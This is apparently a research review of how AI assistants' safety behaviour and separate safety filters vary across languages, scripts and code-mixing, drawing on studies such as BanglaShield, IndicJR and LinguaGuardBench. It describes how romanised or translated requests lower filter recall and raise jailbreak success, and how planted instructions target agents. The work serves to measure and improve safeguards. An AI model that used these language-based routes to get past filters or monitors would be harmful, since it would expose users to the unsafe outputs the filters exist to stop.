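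| γ | The difficulty this language adds to every prompt |
| τ | The extra difficulty of this particular prompt in this particular language |
| α | How sharply the prompt separates robust configurations from weak ones |

In English, δ, γ and τ are zero. If a configuration has θ = 2 and a prompt has β = 0 and α = 1, the chance of a safe answer in English is σ(2), or 88%. If Swahili adds a general difficulty of 0.5, the chance falls to 82%. If the prompt also has a gap of 2 in Swahili, the chance falls to 38%. If the prompt instead has no gap and the configuration is more robust in Swahili, with δ = 1, the chance is 92%, higher than in English.

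The data alone cannot fully separate γ from τ, because a language that makes every prompt harder looks the same as a language in which every prompt has its own gap. The researchers therefore assumed that most gaps are near zero and used the 40 prompts that behaved most alike across languages as fixed points. Their selection method worked well in most simulations, but did worse than a random choice when half the prompts were harder in translation and none were easier. The estimates of τ depend on these assumptions, unlike the raw failure rates.

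The gaps were most common in the rarest languages. Among prompts outside the fixed set, 44% were harder in Javanese than in English, and 34% were harder in Swahili, even after accounting for each language's general difficulty. The share was 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. The largest gaps tended to involve physical harms such as theft and weapons, and the gaps for discrimination were smaller.

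Poor translation explains little of this. Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali rated 945 translations and found 40 poor or unintelligible, but translation quality accounted for only about 1% of the variation in τ. It did matter in a few extreme cases, such as a Bengali translation that turned a word for illegal drugs into the word for medicine. Culture may explain some of the rest. Native speakers judged that 12 of 30 perfectly translated prompts with extreme gaps referred to something foreign to the language's speakers or sounded less threatening in it. Prompts that took more tokens in translation did not have larger gaps, at least when the researchers counted with an OpenAI tokeniser.

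### Assistants that were weakest in English

The researchers expected most assistants to give unsafe answers most often in low-resource languages. Many GPT configurations did, with the highest rates in Swahili or Javanese. But 22 of the 61 configurations gave unsafe answers most often in English, including all 16 from xAI's Grok family, all four from DeepSeek and two of the five from Claude. When the results for all configurations were pooled, English was the least safe language.

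The figure of 22 overstates how many separate assistants behave this way, because it counts the same model at several settings. The reversal held for 6 of 16 models when each was counted once. Grok accounted for most of the difference. Its configurations that answer without step-by-step reasoning gave unsafe answers to 35.4% of prompts in English and 18.8% in Bengali, compared with 10.0% and 6.8% for those that reason first.

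The reversal also appeared on a second benchmark, XSafety, in 22 of 53 configurations, with eight more from GPT and eight fewer from Grok than on the first benchmark. An assistant's weakest language therefore depends partly on the prompts in the test.

The cause of the reversal is unknown. People wrote both sets of prompts in English, and a request may work best in its original wording. Zhang and colleagues reply that this effect should apply to every model family, yet only some reversed. Their argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because translation could make the prompts less effective against every model but cause a reversal only in those whose safeguards were about equally strong in all languages.

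### Not understanding can look like safety

An assistant that doesn't understand a harmful request can't help with it, and a test may record its reply as safe. *The Language Barrier* (2024) reported that answers in low-resource languages were both more harmful and less relevant than those in high-resource languages. The English reversal could be an illusion if Grok merely failed to follow the prompts in other languages.

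Zhang and colleagues checked this by using a second model, GPT-4.1 mini, to look for signs that Grok had not understood, such as asking for a translation, saying it could not read the script, or answering off topic because of the language. They then recalculated the failure rates without those responses.

| Language | Unsafe responses | Responses showing incomprehension | Unsafe responses after correction |
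|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.0% | 0.6% | 22.3% |
| Javanese | 15.4% | 4.0% | 16.1% |
| Swahili | 14.7% | 1.8% | 15.0% |
| Bengali | 12.3% | 0.7% | 12.5% |

The correction hardly changes the rates, and English stays 6 to 10 points above the other languages. For incomprehension to explain the whole difference in Javanese, about three in ten responses would have to be misunderstandings, but the check found one in 25. The researchers also read 300 prompt-response pairs from the reversed configurations and found that the English responses complied in detail, while those in low-resource languages were short refusals.

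However, the check only catches misunderstanding that shows in the reply. It treats every refusal as understanding, so an assistant that recognised one alarming word and refused would pass. Harmless prompts would reveal this, because an assistant that refuses without understanding should refuse many of them too. MultiJail has no matching set of harmless prompts, but Aziz and colleagues included one. The table gives the percentage of harmful prompts each assistant refused, then the percentage of harmless ones.

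| Language | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 23 / 9 | 86 / 1 | 39 / 1 |
| Amharic | 4 / 5 | 73 / 14 | 10 / 7 |
| Burmese | 30 / 8 | 55 / 4 | 40 / 8 |
| Khmer | 31 / 7 | 74 / 5 | 45 / 5 |
| Sinhala | 41 / 12 | 67 / 6 | 41 / 5 |
| Yoruba | 44 / 40 | 67 / 30 | 21 / 10 |

Of the six languages, Qwen refused harmful prompts most often in Yoruba. But it refused harmless Yoruba prompts almost as often, so those refusals are weak evidence that it recognised harm. Gemma's 86% refusal rate for harmful Swahili prompts is much better evidence of protection, because it refused only 1% of harmless ones.

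Poor translations and flawed scoring also distort measured rates of harmful answers. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) audited 296 translated requests per language and found that 96.6% of the Haitian Creole translations fully preserved both meaning and harmful intent, compared with 74.0% of the Igbo ones. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) traced lower rates of harmful answers in two African languages to poor machine translation rather than stronger safeguards. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) shows that scoring can also overstate these rates, because some methods count an assistant as having given a harmful answer when it has only translated the request back into English.

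### Does protection weaken as languages get rarer?

The usual rule is that rarer languages have weaker protection. In their review, Lemofouet and colleagues describe consistent findings that vulnerabilities increase in low-resource languages. Strong early evidence came from *All Languages Matter* (2023), which introduced XSafety and found that all four assistants it tested were less safe in each of the other languages than in English. But even in that study, safety did not closely follow how well-resourced a language was. Japanese was among the least safe languages, although it belongs to the best-resourced class in the earlier table.

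*Global Security Blind Spots* (Migone, 2026) is the widest recent survey, covering ten assistants and 79 languages. It found that when the English response had been safe, translation led to an unsafe one at mean rates of 21.9% to 44.4%. However, the ranking of languages is hard to separate from how often the translations had broken down into degenerate text. Any measure that starts from safe English responses also cannot detect the reverse case, in which an assistant fails in English but refuses in translation.

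Neuwinger and colleagues compared English with translations in both directions. They used 200 requests from the HarmBench benchmark in 60 languages and 500 from the WildGuard benchmark in 44 languages. The table shows the percentage of requests that drew a harmful answer, averaged over the translated versions.

| Assistant | HarmBench, English | HarmBench, translated | WildGuard, English | WildGuard, translated |
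|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | 0.0 | 1.9 | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5 | 4.2 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Apertus 8B | 8.5 | 10.1 | 4.3 | 10.5 |
| Apertus 70B | 8.5 | 13.0 | 3.2 | 14.2 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.0 | 13.7 | 2.8 | 10.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0 | 5.3 | 6.7 | 5.6 |

Olmo looks perfectly safe on HarmBench in English but fails on about one in seven requests in translation. Llama does worse in English on both sets. Gemma does worse in English on one set and worse in translation on the other, though its difference on HarmBench is small enough to be chance. The English requests kept their original wording while the translated ones were somewhat rewritten, which may explain part of the differences.

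On this evidence, assistants tend to refuse fewer harmful prompts in low-resource languages, but language alone is a poor guide to how a particular assistant will respond. The three models that Aziz and colleagues tested all refused far less in low-resource languages on average, but Gemma 2 refused as many harmful prompts in Swahili as Qwen2.5 did in high-resource languages. In Zhang and colleagues' data, a prompt's language alone predicted whether the response would be safe with an AUC of 0.53, barely better than chance. The full item response model reached 0.94, or 0.89 without the gaps specific to a prompt and language. The assistant and the prompt therefore matter much more than the language alone, at least across those ten languages. Most of these assistants are small or inexpensive models, and newer ones may differ.

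### What carries over to separate filters

If an assistant misinterprets a harmful request, its useless answer does no harm, but a filter that misinterprets the request may give it a low score and let it through to the assistant. Filters are often much smaller than the assistants they protect, so the assistant may correctly interpret a request that the filter did not.

There is also little reason to expect the English reversal in filters trained mainly on English. HaloGuard shows no sign of it. Its first version missed fewer harmful prompts in English than in any other language group. *HaloGuard 2.0* reports that the later multilingual filter missed 4.6% of harmful responses in English and 22.2% in Hindi, the largest gap from English among the 17 languages tested. Hindi is not a rare language, and Aziz and colleagues class it as medium-resource. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*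 (2026) found that filters that check AI agents' actions tended to make more errors in rarer languages, though the increase varied by filter.

Missed harmful prompts are easy to overlook when a filter is judged by its precision, the share of its blocks that are correct. *SingGuard* (2026) reports that several filters achieve high precision by flagging very little outside English. For example, if a filter blocks 20 of 100 harmful prompts and one of 100 harmless prompts in a language, about 95% of its blocks are correct, but it has missed 80% of the harmful prompts.

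## When one language is written in another script or mixed with a second

A filter's errors can change when the same language is written in a different script, partly because the training text for languages such as Hindi, Bangla and Arabic is mostly in their native scripts.

### An ordinary way of typing

*Script Gap* (Khullar, Desai and colleagues, 2025) provides a rare count of the scripts people type in, based on a sample of 3,153 WhatsApp messages that mothers, pregnant women and caregivers sent to a maternal health service in India. Romanised text made up 56% of the sample, native script 34% and English 10%. More than four in five Hindi messages were romanised, as were nearly three in four Telugu messages.

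In *Indi-RomCoM*, Das, Parmar and colleagues (2026) give the Hindi-English example "Yeh loan ke liye mujhe kya karna padega?", which asks what the speaker has to do to get a loan. They attribute this way of writing to convenience and to typing by sound on phones. Young Arabic speakers also text in Latin letters, and *Jailbreaking LLMs with Arabic Transliteration and Arabizi* (2024) reports that GPT-4 refused harmful requests less reliably in Arabic typed this way.

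If a filter misses more harmful text when it is romanised, an attacker can evade it more often by typing in Latin letters. Most people who type this way aren't trying to evade anything, but they get weaker protection too. If an operator treated Latin letters as suspicious, the filter would block most of the Hindi speakers in the WhatsApp sample.

### How one word becomes different tokens

The Hindi word for water is पानी, which people type in Latin letters as "pani" or "paani". In the usual text encoding, each Devanagari character takes three bytes and each Latin letter takes one, so the four characters of पानी take 12 bytes and the four letters of "pani" take four. The two forms have no bytes in common, so a tokeniser that works on bytes cannot give them a common token.

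A tokeniser built on plenty of Hindi text may merge the 12 bytes of "पानी" ("water") into a single token. The same tokeniser may cut the romanised form, "pani", into "pan" and "i", and the model probably learned "pan" mostly from English text about cooking. The model can still learn that the two forms mean the same thing, but only if its training data contains enough romanised Hindi.

Spelling makes romanised text harder to filter. *Ceasing hate with MoH* (2021) points out that Devanagari has 33 consonants and 13 vowels, while the Latin alphabet has 21 and 5, so one Hindi word can have several romanised spellings. One romanised spelling can also stand for several words. For example, "kam" may mean "less" or "work", which have different spellings in Devanagari. *BanTH* (2024) lists similar problems in romanised Bangla, including inconsistent spelling and the loss of features that only the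 original script marks.

Romanised South Asian text usually takes about as many tokens as native script, or fewer, so token counts are unlikely to be the main problem. Romanisation also makes languages share more tokens, according to *Happiness is Sharing a Vocabulary* (2025), and this can help a model trained on romanised text. A filter without that training may instead treat the shared tokens as fragments of English.

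In *Attributional Safety Failures in Large Language Models under Code-Mixed Perturbations*, Banerjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) found that words signalling harm tended to influence an assistant's reply less in text that mixes languages than in English.

### The same Bangla requests in three forms

A test can isolate the effect of script only if it uses the same message in each written form. In *BanglaShield*, Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues (2026) built such a test for Bangla, which roughly 250 million people speak. They collected 10,245 prompts from five safety datasets and a set of negative product reviews, which they turned into harmless customer-support requests. They then used fixed rules to label each prompt safe, offensive, harmful or severe.

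A translation model transliterated every prompt into Latin letters. For the code-mixed form, a program replaced about 40% of the words with English, Hindi or Urdu ones. All three forms of a prompt kept the same label and were never split between the training and test data.

Of the 2,049 test prompts, 698 were safe and 1,351 had one of the three unsafe labels. Six general language models received a short instruction to classify each prompt, and three separate filters produced their usual outputs. A miss is an unsafe prompt that a model or filter labelled safe.

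| System | Miss rate, Bangla script | Miss rate, code-mixed | Miss rate, romanised | False positive rate, Bangla script | False positive rate, code-mixed | False positive rate, romanised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 47.4% | 47.3% | 49.1% | 0.4% | 1.4% | 0.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50.2% | 46.8% | 60.7% | 0.6% | 4.3% | 3.7% |
| Command A+ | 49.2% | 57.9% | 87.8% | 0.6% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
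| GPT-4.1 mini | 51.8% | 55.5% | 61.2% | 0.7% | 1.4% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.8% | 37.7% | 54.4% | 1.1% | 2.0% | 2.1% |
| TigerLLM 9B | 47.6% | 49.6% | 67.4% | 1.4% | 3.7% | 2.6% |
| **Average of the six language models** | 47.0% | 49.1% | 63.4% | 0.8% | 2.3% | 1.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 57.3% | 60.1% | 51.8% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 19.8% |
| PolyGuard-Qwen 7B | 32.7% | 35.2% | 60.4% | 2.3% | 2.4% | 5.6% |
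| IndicGuard 4B | 30.3% | 32.3% | 62.9% | 10.6% | 9.9% | 4.7% |

The language models labelled 47.0% of the unsafe prompts as safe in Bangla script and 63.4% when the prompts were romanised. Gemma 4's results barely changed, but Command A+ missed nearly nine in ten unsafe romanised prompts. TigerLLM, a model built specifically for Bangla, lost about 20 points. In Bangla script, the six models flagged only 0.8% of the safe prompts, so almost all of their errors were unsafe prompts labelled as safe.

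The three filters failed in different ways. PolyGuard's miss rate rose from 32.7% to 60.4% and its false positive rate more than doubled, so changing the threshold could not return both to their Bangla-script levels. IndicGuard, which *IndicGuard* (2026) describes as trained on 11 languages, had a similar rise in misses, from 30.3% to 62.9%. But it flagged fewer safe prompts, so it was passing more romanised text, both safe and harmful.

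Llama Guard 3's miss rate instead fell, from 57.3% to 51.8%, but the share of safe prompts it flagged rose from 1.0% to 19.8% when they were romanised. It had become more likely to flag romanised text, whether harmful or safe. Its developers never claimed that it supported Bangla. *UNITYAI-GUARD* (2025) notes that Hindi is the only Indian language among the eight that Llama Guard 3 supports.

The pattern is similar for the most severe prompts. PolyGuard missed 16.2% of them in Bangla script and 44.5% when romanised, while IndicGuard missed 16.4% and 51.5% respectively. Llama Guard 3 missed about 37% in both forms, so the extra romanised prompts it caught were all in the milder categories.

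Code-mixing had a much smaller effect, raising each filter's miss rate by two or three points. However, the mixed prompts kept most of their words in Bangla script. People who mix languages in everyday messages often write the whole sentence in Latin letters, as in the question about a loan, and this test doesn't cover that combination.

The researchers also calculated what would happen if each filter screened prompts to the six language models. Without a filter, the models complied with 35.8% of harmful and severe prompts in Bangla script and 34.0% of romanised ones. IndicGuard would have cut these rates to 16.5% and 22.6%. It would also have blocked 63% of the offensive prompts in Bangla script, most of which the researchers thought an assistant should answer.

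### A classifier trained on all three forms

Kabir and colleagues then trained their own filter, also called BanglaShield. It has 237 million parameters, less than a hundredth as many as Gemma 4 31B. They started from MuRIL, a model already trained on Indian-language text paired with translations and transliterations, and trained it further on 7,172 prompts in all three forms. The filter missed 0.7% of unsafe prompts in Bangla script, 1.0% of code-mixed ones and 0.4% of romanised ones.

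The researchers also trained versions on one form at a time to test whether all three were necessary. The table gives each version's F1 score for assigning the four labels, averaged across them.

| Trained on | Tested on Bangla script | Tested on code-mixed | Tested on romanised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangla script | 87.2 | 76.3 | 39.4 |
| Code-mixed | 81.2 | 85.9 | 42.9 |
| Romanised | 44.7 | 34.6 | 80.2 |
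| All three | 87.8 | 88.3 | 84.4 |

The version trained only on Bangla script did badly on romanised text, and vice versa, even though MuRIL had already been trained on transliterated text. A model's familiarity with both scripts therefore doesn't guarantee that training it to detect harm in one will work for the other. Training on all three forms didn't worsen results on Bangla script and improved them on the other two.

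### Limits of the Bangla test

The very low miss rates of the new filter would probably not hold in real use. The researchers tested it only on prompts from the same six sources as its training prompts, and the labels followed rules based on each source's own categories. A filter can do well on such a test by recognising the style of a source. The other systems had no training on these labels, so the comparison with them is uneven.

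The harmless prompts are an even bigger weakness. Of the 698 in the test, 576 were product complaints built from templates. The new filter classified all of these correctly, so its false positives were all among the other 122. Its published scores imply about 17 false positives in Bangla script and about 24 when romanised, or roughly one in seven and one in five of those 122 prompts. The other systems' low false positive rates are also based mainly on the complaints, so they are weak evidence of how those systems treat harmless questions on sensitive subjects.

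The miss rates reported for the existing systems may be overstated. Rules labelled whole categories of prompts at once, such as every XSafety prompt about mental health as "harmful", and nobody checked the individual labels. Passing an offensive prompt also counted as a miss, although the researchers expected assistants to give such prompts a useful or safe answer. These problems affect the same prompts in every form, so they can't easily explain why misses rose so much after romanisation.

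Errors in the machine romanisation, which nobody checked by hand, could explain part of it. Real users spell less consistently, which may make their messages harder to classify, but they also use spellings that models are more likely to have seen.

Khullar and colleagues' health study suggests that machine-made text is a reasonable substitute for real messages, at least for testing how well language models judge a message's urgency. On the real messages, the stronger models' F1 scores were 1 to 8 points lower for romanised text than for native script. On 453 prompts that GPT-4o had put into both scripts, the average drop was 5.4 points.

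### Why romanised text can look safer

Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026), in *IndicJR*, report what looks like the opposite result. They tested twelve assistants in twelve South Asian languages with 45,216 prompts. In one part of the test, each assistant had to state in a structured answer whether it would comply, refuse or abstain. The attack success rate fell from 75.5% in native script to 41.6% when romanised and 48.8% when the text mixed the two scripts. It fell in all twelve languages, including Bangla, where it dropped from 76.7% to 41.0%.

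But the "attacks" in that test put manipulative wording around harmless Wikipedia passages, so complying with them did no harm. The lower success rate could therefore mean more over-refusal instead of better protection. Answers in an invalid format also counted as abstentions, so an assistant that failed to follow the romanised text could look safer. When the assistants could answer freely, they complied with 93% to 100% of these prompts.

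The drop also varied widely across models, from 64 points for Gemma 2 and 59 for Cohere's Command A to 9 for GPT-4o and close to zero for two others. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri link the drop to how tokenisers split romanised text, but the correlations they report are only about 0.3, which would account for roughly a tenth of the variation.

BanglaShield's results show how both findings can be true. Romanising the prompts reduced Command A+'s compliance with harmful and severe requests from 32.0% to 17.8%. Its share of appropriate answers to merely offensive prompts also fell, from 71.0% to 25.2%, which suggests that it looked safer because it often failed to interpret the prompts correctly. The same weakness made it worse as a filter. When used as a classifier, it missed 87.8% of romanised unsafe prompts.

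In IndicJR, four of the six assistants complied with harmful requests more often when the requests were romanised. For GPT-4.1 mini, the rate rose from 44.2% to 53.0%. This is good evidence that changing the script alters how assistants behave, but it gives no reason to think that romanised text poses no problem for filters.

### Evidence from Hindi and Urdu

Language models and filters show a similar weakness in Hindi. Das and colleagues tested 19 language models on romanised text that mixed English with Hindi, Bengali, Gujarati or Tamil. Of the seven tasks, detecting toxic text was one of the two on which the models were least accurate. Average accuracy across all seven tended to fall as the share of Indian-language words grew. A program generated the text, but native speakers rated how natural it sounded. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* found that even recent multilingual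 standalone filters performed near chance on romanised Hindi.

Models can fail on romanised text even when they understand it. Khullar and colleagues had another model read the reasoning behind wrong answers on the real health messages. The original model had understood the message in 73% of the errors on romanised Hindi, but in only 26% of those on romanised Telugu. On prompts that the model had understood in both scripts, the F1 score was still lower for romanised text (70.9) than for native script (74.8). Better comprehension would remove some of the gap but probably not all of it.

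The evidence from Urdu is less clear. In *Unseen Harm*, Kara-Isitt, Khosla and Swift (2026) asked five language models to label the same posts in Urdu script and in English translation. The models labelled between 2.4% and 9.9% of all posts as hateful or offensive in English but normal in Urdu. The miss rates among harmful posts alone would be higher. Contrary to the Bangla results, labels were most stable on romanised and code-mixed posts. But each form came from a single separate dataset, so the difference may be due to the posts rather than the script.

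Few tests of filters use code-mixed prompts that people wrote themselves. *Going PLACES* (2026) collected some from people testing image generators, then translated the non-English parts into English. For 2.13% of the prompts, Google's ShieldGemma filter flagged the English version but passed the mixed one. The filter rated more than 90% of prompts safe in either form, so that 2.13% is at least a fifth of the prompts it flagged in English.

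### Converting text to its own script first

An operator can convert romanised text to its native script before filtering it, instead of training the filter on every form. Khullar and colleagues tested this conversion with models that judged the urgency of messages. It raised GPT-4o's F1 score on romanised messages from 75.9 to 80.1, and that of a Qwen3 model from 70.5 to 78.0. Both new scores were close to or above the models' scores on messages that people had written in native script. The gains were slightly larger than those from translating the messages into English.

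Nobody appears to have run the same test on the three filters in the Bangla study, but its figures show roughly how much they could gain. With perfect conversion, each filter would perform as well as it does on Bangla script. PolyGuard's miss rate would fall from 60.4% to 32.7%. IndicGuard's would fall from 62.9% to 30.3%, but its false positive rate would rise from 4.7% to 10.6%. Llama Guard 3's false positive rate would fall from 19.8% to 1.0%, so the main benefit would be to harmless users.

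Conversion would help less in practice because the system must first identify a message in Latin letters as Bangla rather than English, then select which words to leave unconverted, then interpret each ambiguous spelling. A wrong interpretation can remove the word that made a message harmful or add a harmful word that wasn't in the original.

Converting every message can also make results worse. When Khullar and colleagues had GPT-4o convert each message and then reason about it step by step, the share of romanised emergencies it recognised fell from 64.3% to 51.7%. Some of that loss may come from the added reasoning. When they converted only the messages that the model had first labelled as having too little information, which were only about a quarter of the total, it recognised 69.3% of romanised emergencies.

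A safety filter could do something similar by converting only messages whose scores fall near the threshold. This would work only if the scores reflect the filter's uncertainty. If a harmful romanised message scores well below the threshold, it will never be converted.

Another option is to score both the original and the converted text and block the message if either score is too high. With perfect conversion, PolyGuard would then miss at most 32.7% of the unsafe Bangla prompts. But each version adds its own false positives, so PolyGuard would block between 5.6% and 7.9% of the safe prompts, compared with 2.3% in Bangla script alone.

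*BanglaVeilGuard* (Hassan and Hossain, 2026) gives a single classifier the original text and several cleaned-up versions of it. One standardises characters, another adds Bangla hints for common romanised words, and a third corrects frequent misspellings. The classifier compares short runs of letters, which helps when spelling is inconsistent. For example, "pani" and "paani" both contain "ani". Standardising also removes invisible characters that a sender could use to break up a word, but it leaves look-alike letters from other alphabets unchanged.

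On 354 test prompts in six written forms of Bangla, this filter had a miss rate of 11.5%. Its main drawback was that it blocked harmless messages in dialect or with irregular spelling. This may be partly because the filter blocks messages it cannot label confidently, as well as those it labels unsafe. In the test, the filter was also given the written form of each prompt, which a real system would have to identify.

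*Conditional Reliability of Toxicity Signals for Multilingual and Code-Mixed Abuse Detection* (2026) describes a system that combines an English toxicity score, an abuse score for Indian languages and a set of rules, and learns how much weight to give each for a given message. The researchers tested it on data from a different source than its training data. Of the tenth of messages it rated most likely to be abusive, 88.3% were abusive, compared with 84.6% for an ordinary classifier.

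## When the request and the rest of the input are in different languages

A filter that checks an AI agent's actions typically reads a policy setting out what to block, the user's request, a log of what the agent has read and done so far, and the agent's proposed next action. The policy is usually in English, and the log often is too, whatever language the user writes in. If someone asks in Turkish for a hotel in Paris, the filter has to judge an English booking command against an English log and a Turkish request. The verdict should be the same as for an English request, because the booking is the same.

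One part of the input can affect a filter's verdict on another even when both are in the same language. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test in Southeast Asian languages, found that filters shown a harmful prompt alongside the reply tended to flag the reply because of the prompt rather than its own content. Developers also mix languages on purpose. *AprielGuard* (2025), which presents a filter of the same name, translated test conversations into eight languages but left the speaker labels in English, because the filter relies on them to tell the user from the assistant.

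### One action, six languages of request

*Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* isolates the effect of the request's language with a benchmark called LinguaGuardBench. The benchmark contains 1,220 steps taken by AI agents in banking, travel, office and messaging tasks, 868 of them labelled harmless and 352 harmful. The steps come from only 58 user requests. The researchers translated each request into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic and left the log, the proposed action and the label unchanged.

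The danger in these tasks comes mainly from instructions that an outsider has planted in something the agent reads, such as an email or a web page. The filter is meant to protect the user. If it misses more harmful actions when the request is in Amharic, Amharic speakers are harmed even though they did nothing to evade the filter.

Filters can change their verdicts for trivial reasons, so the researchers added two kinds of control. They made a whitespace edit, which adds a trailing space and removes doubled ones, and they reworded each request in English in six ways, including typing errors, a very polite version and a paraphrase written by a person. They then calculated a placebo-adjusted flip rate for each filter and language:

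adjusted flip rate = share of verdicts that change after translation − share that change after the whitespace edit

ShieldAgent, a filter built for agents, changed 12.1% of its verdicts when the requests were in Swahili and 1.6% after the whitespace edit. Its adjusted flip rate was therefore 10.5 percentage points. The subtraction matters because some filters change many verdicts after the whitespace edit alone, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which changed 12.7%.

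The researchers tested 19 filters, most of them general language models that received the same English instructions. Four were built specifically to judge agents. One is a control version of Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash that never receives the user's request. gpt-oss-120b has no results for translated requests because of usage limits, and Gemma 4 E2B blocked so little that its results are uninformative.

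### How many verdicts changed

The table gives the average adjusted flip rate, in percentage points.

| Filters | French | German | Turkish | Swahili | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine with fewer than 13 billion parameters | 1.5 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| of which five general models | 0.7 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| of which four purpose-built filters | 2.5 | 3.4 | 4.3 | 6.4 | 6.2 |
| Larger open models (only two in Swahili and Amharic) | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 2.1 |

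Among the small filters, the rate is higher for languages with fewer resources. In Joshi and colleagues' scheme, French and German are in class 5, the best-resourced class, Turkish is in class 4, and Swahili and Amharic are in class 2. The purpose-built filters changed their verdicts about twice as often as general models of similar size, possibly because their documented training data is in English.

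Translating a request had more effect than rewording it in English for every filter whose verdicts changed at all. ShieldAgent's adjusted flip rate was 7.7 points across the translations and 3.5 across the English rewordings. For AgentDoG, another purpose-built filter, the rates were 4.3 and 1.8. Wording still mattered in some cases, with the polite version lowering one small filter's false positive rate by 4.8 points and raising another's by 3.0.

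A changed verdict can be a new mistake or a corrected one, and the two can cancel out in the error rate. AgentDoG changed 9.3% of its verdicts in Swahili, but its false positive rate fell by less than a percentage point because it newly blocked almost as many harmless steps as it unblocked. It flagged every harmful step in every language. The changes are still a problem for individual users, since the filter may block a task in Swahili that it would have allowed in English.

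Amharic is the only one of the five languages not written in Latin letters, so the test can't separate the effect of a rare language from that of an unfamiliar script. Swahili allows a partial comparison because it is in the same resource class but uses Latin letters. The small filters flipped about as often in both languages. In Amharic, however, most of the larger shifts in false positives were increases, with ShieldAgent the main exception, while in Swahili they went in both directions. That difference could come from the script, but one language in Ge'ez script isn't enough to show it. The translations into Amharic and Swahili are also less certain because nobody on the team reads either language. The researchers relied on two judge models and on translating the requests back into English, and they repaired four of the 58 Amharic requests.

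### Size and the kind of error

Filters of different sizes tended to make different errors. Among open models with 12 to 30 billion parameters, the large shifts were all increases in the share of harmless steps blocked, by up to 5.0 points. Every statistically significant rise in the miss rate was in a filter with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the largest was 7.4 points. The next table shows both error rates for eight filters with the requests in English and in Amharic.

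| Filter | Parameters | False positive rate, English | False positive rate, Amharic | Miss rate, English | Miss rate, Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | not public | 1.2% | 1.2% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 30 billion | 33.8% | 38.8% | 2.3% | 0.6% |
| Qwen 3.8 | 27 billion | 35.0% | 35.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 | 12 billion | 30.3% | 33.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Nemotron Nano | 9 billion | 17.2% | 15.8% | 46.0% | 53.4% |
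| Qwen 3.5 | 9 billion | 26.2% | 28.7% | 13.6% | 12.2% |
| TS-Guard (purpose-built) | 7.6 billion | 7.1% | 8.9% | 10.8% | 10.5% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 4 billion | 29.8% | 31.1% | 22.7% | 21.0% |

When the requests were in Amharic, Nemotron 3.5 blocked about 43 more of the 868 harmless steps, and Nemotron Nano passed about 26 more of the 352 harmful steps.

There are several exceptions. Qwen 3.8 hardly changed, although it is mid-sized. TS-Guard is small but behaved like the larger open models. It blocked more harmless steps in German (3.6 points) and Turkish (2.8 points), but fewer in Swahili. ShieldAgent improved when the requests were not in English. It blocked 44% of harmless steps with English requests and 4 to 8 points fewer with requests in every other language, without missing significantly more harmful steps.

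Size may not be the cause of the pattern. The four filters with clear losses of recall were Nemotron Nano, Nemotron 3 Nano, Qwen 3.5 9B and a purpose-built filter called Safiron, and they had caught only 41% to 86% of harmful steps in English. None of the filters that caught more than 90% in English had a significant loss, and three of those had 7 billion parameters or fewer. A filter that blocks nearly everything harmful in English, and a third of what is harmless, can become much less strict before it starts to miss attacks. How much a filter blocks in English therefore predicts the kind of error it makes about as well as its size does, and with so few filters the two explanations are hard to tell apart.

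The researchers class Gemini 3.8 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Zhipu's GLM 5.2 as frontier models, and the results for these three moved by about a point at most. Only Gemini was tested in Swahili and Amharic, and it had also produced the translations. In a control version with the request removed, Gemini gave the same verdict in all 3,660 comparisons. Its results were stable because it wasn't using the request at all and could spot a planted instruction from the log alone.

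That stability may not extend to tasks in which the user asks for something harmful. The same two researchers ran the control on such tasks in a separate study, *ToolRosetta* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026), and removing the request lowered Gemini's recall from 83% to 76%. A filter that relies on the request can lose more accuracy when it reads the request's language poorly, but nobody has yet translated the requests in those tasks to test this.

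The averages also hide large differences between requests. When the requests were in Turkish, TS-Guard went from blocking 12% to 92% of the 26 steps in one request to recommend a highly rated hotel in Paris. That request accounts for nearly a fifth of all TS-Guard's changed verdicts in Turkish. In Amharic, Nemotron 3.5 went from blocking 36% to 93% of the steps in a request to show unread emails. Most of the other extreme cases were long requests that list several tasks in order. Some of the smaller shifts that count as significant may be chance, because a few requests strongly affect the results and the researchers' margins of error treat the 589 recorded agent runs as independent, although only 58 requests were translated.

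Changes unrelated to human language can affect these filters much more than translation does. Demirkiran and Ernstberger rewrote the proposed action in each of the same 1,220 steps as a shell command (a line of text typed to an operating system) with the same effect. TS-Guard's false positive rate rose from 7.8% to 29%, and those of ShieldAgent, AgentDoG and Safiron rose by 27 to 47 points. The rate barely changed for a fifth purpose-built filter, StepGuard, which was not in the translation test. Its developers had trained it on examples that share a context but differ in the action, which may have led it to classify actions by their effects.

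### Whether the mismatch causes the changes

Translation may have its effect because the filter handles the second language poorly, or because the filter reacts to a mismatch between two parts of its input. The researchers looked for evidence in the logs, where agents often restate their task as they work. In about 60% of the steps, the log repeats most of the words of the original English request. The table compares adjusted flip rates, in points, for steps with and without this repetition.

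| Filter | Log repeats the English request | Log does not repeat it |
|---|---|---|
| TS-Guard | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| Safiron | 4.0 | 1.3 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 2.2 | 1.2 |
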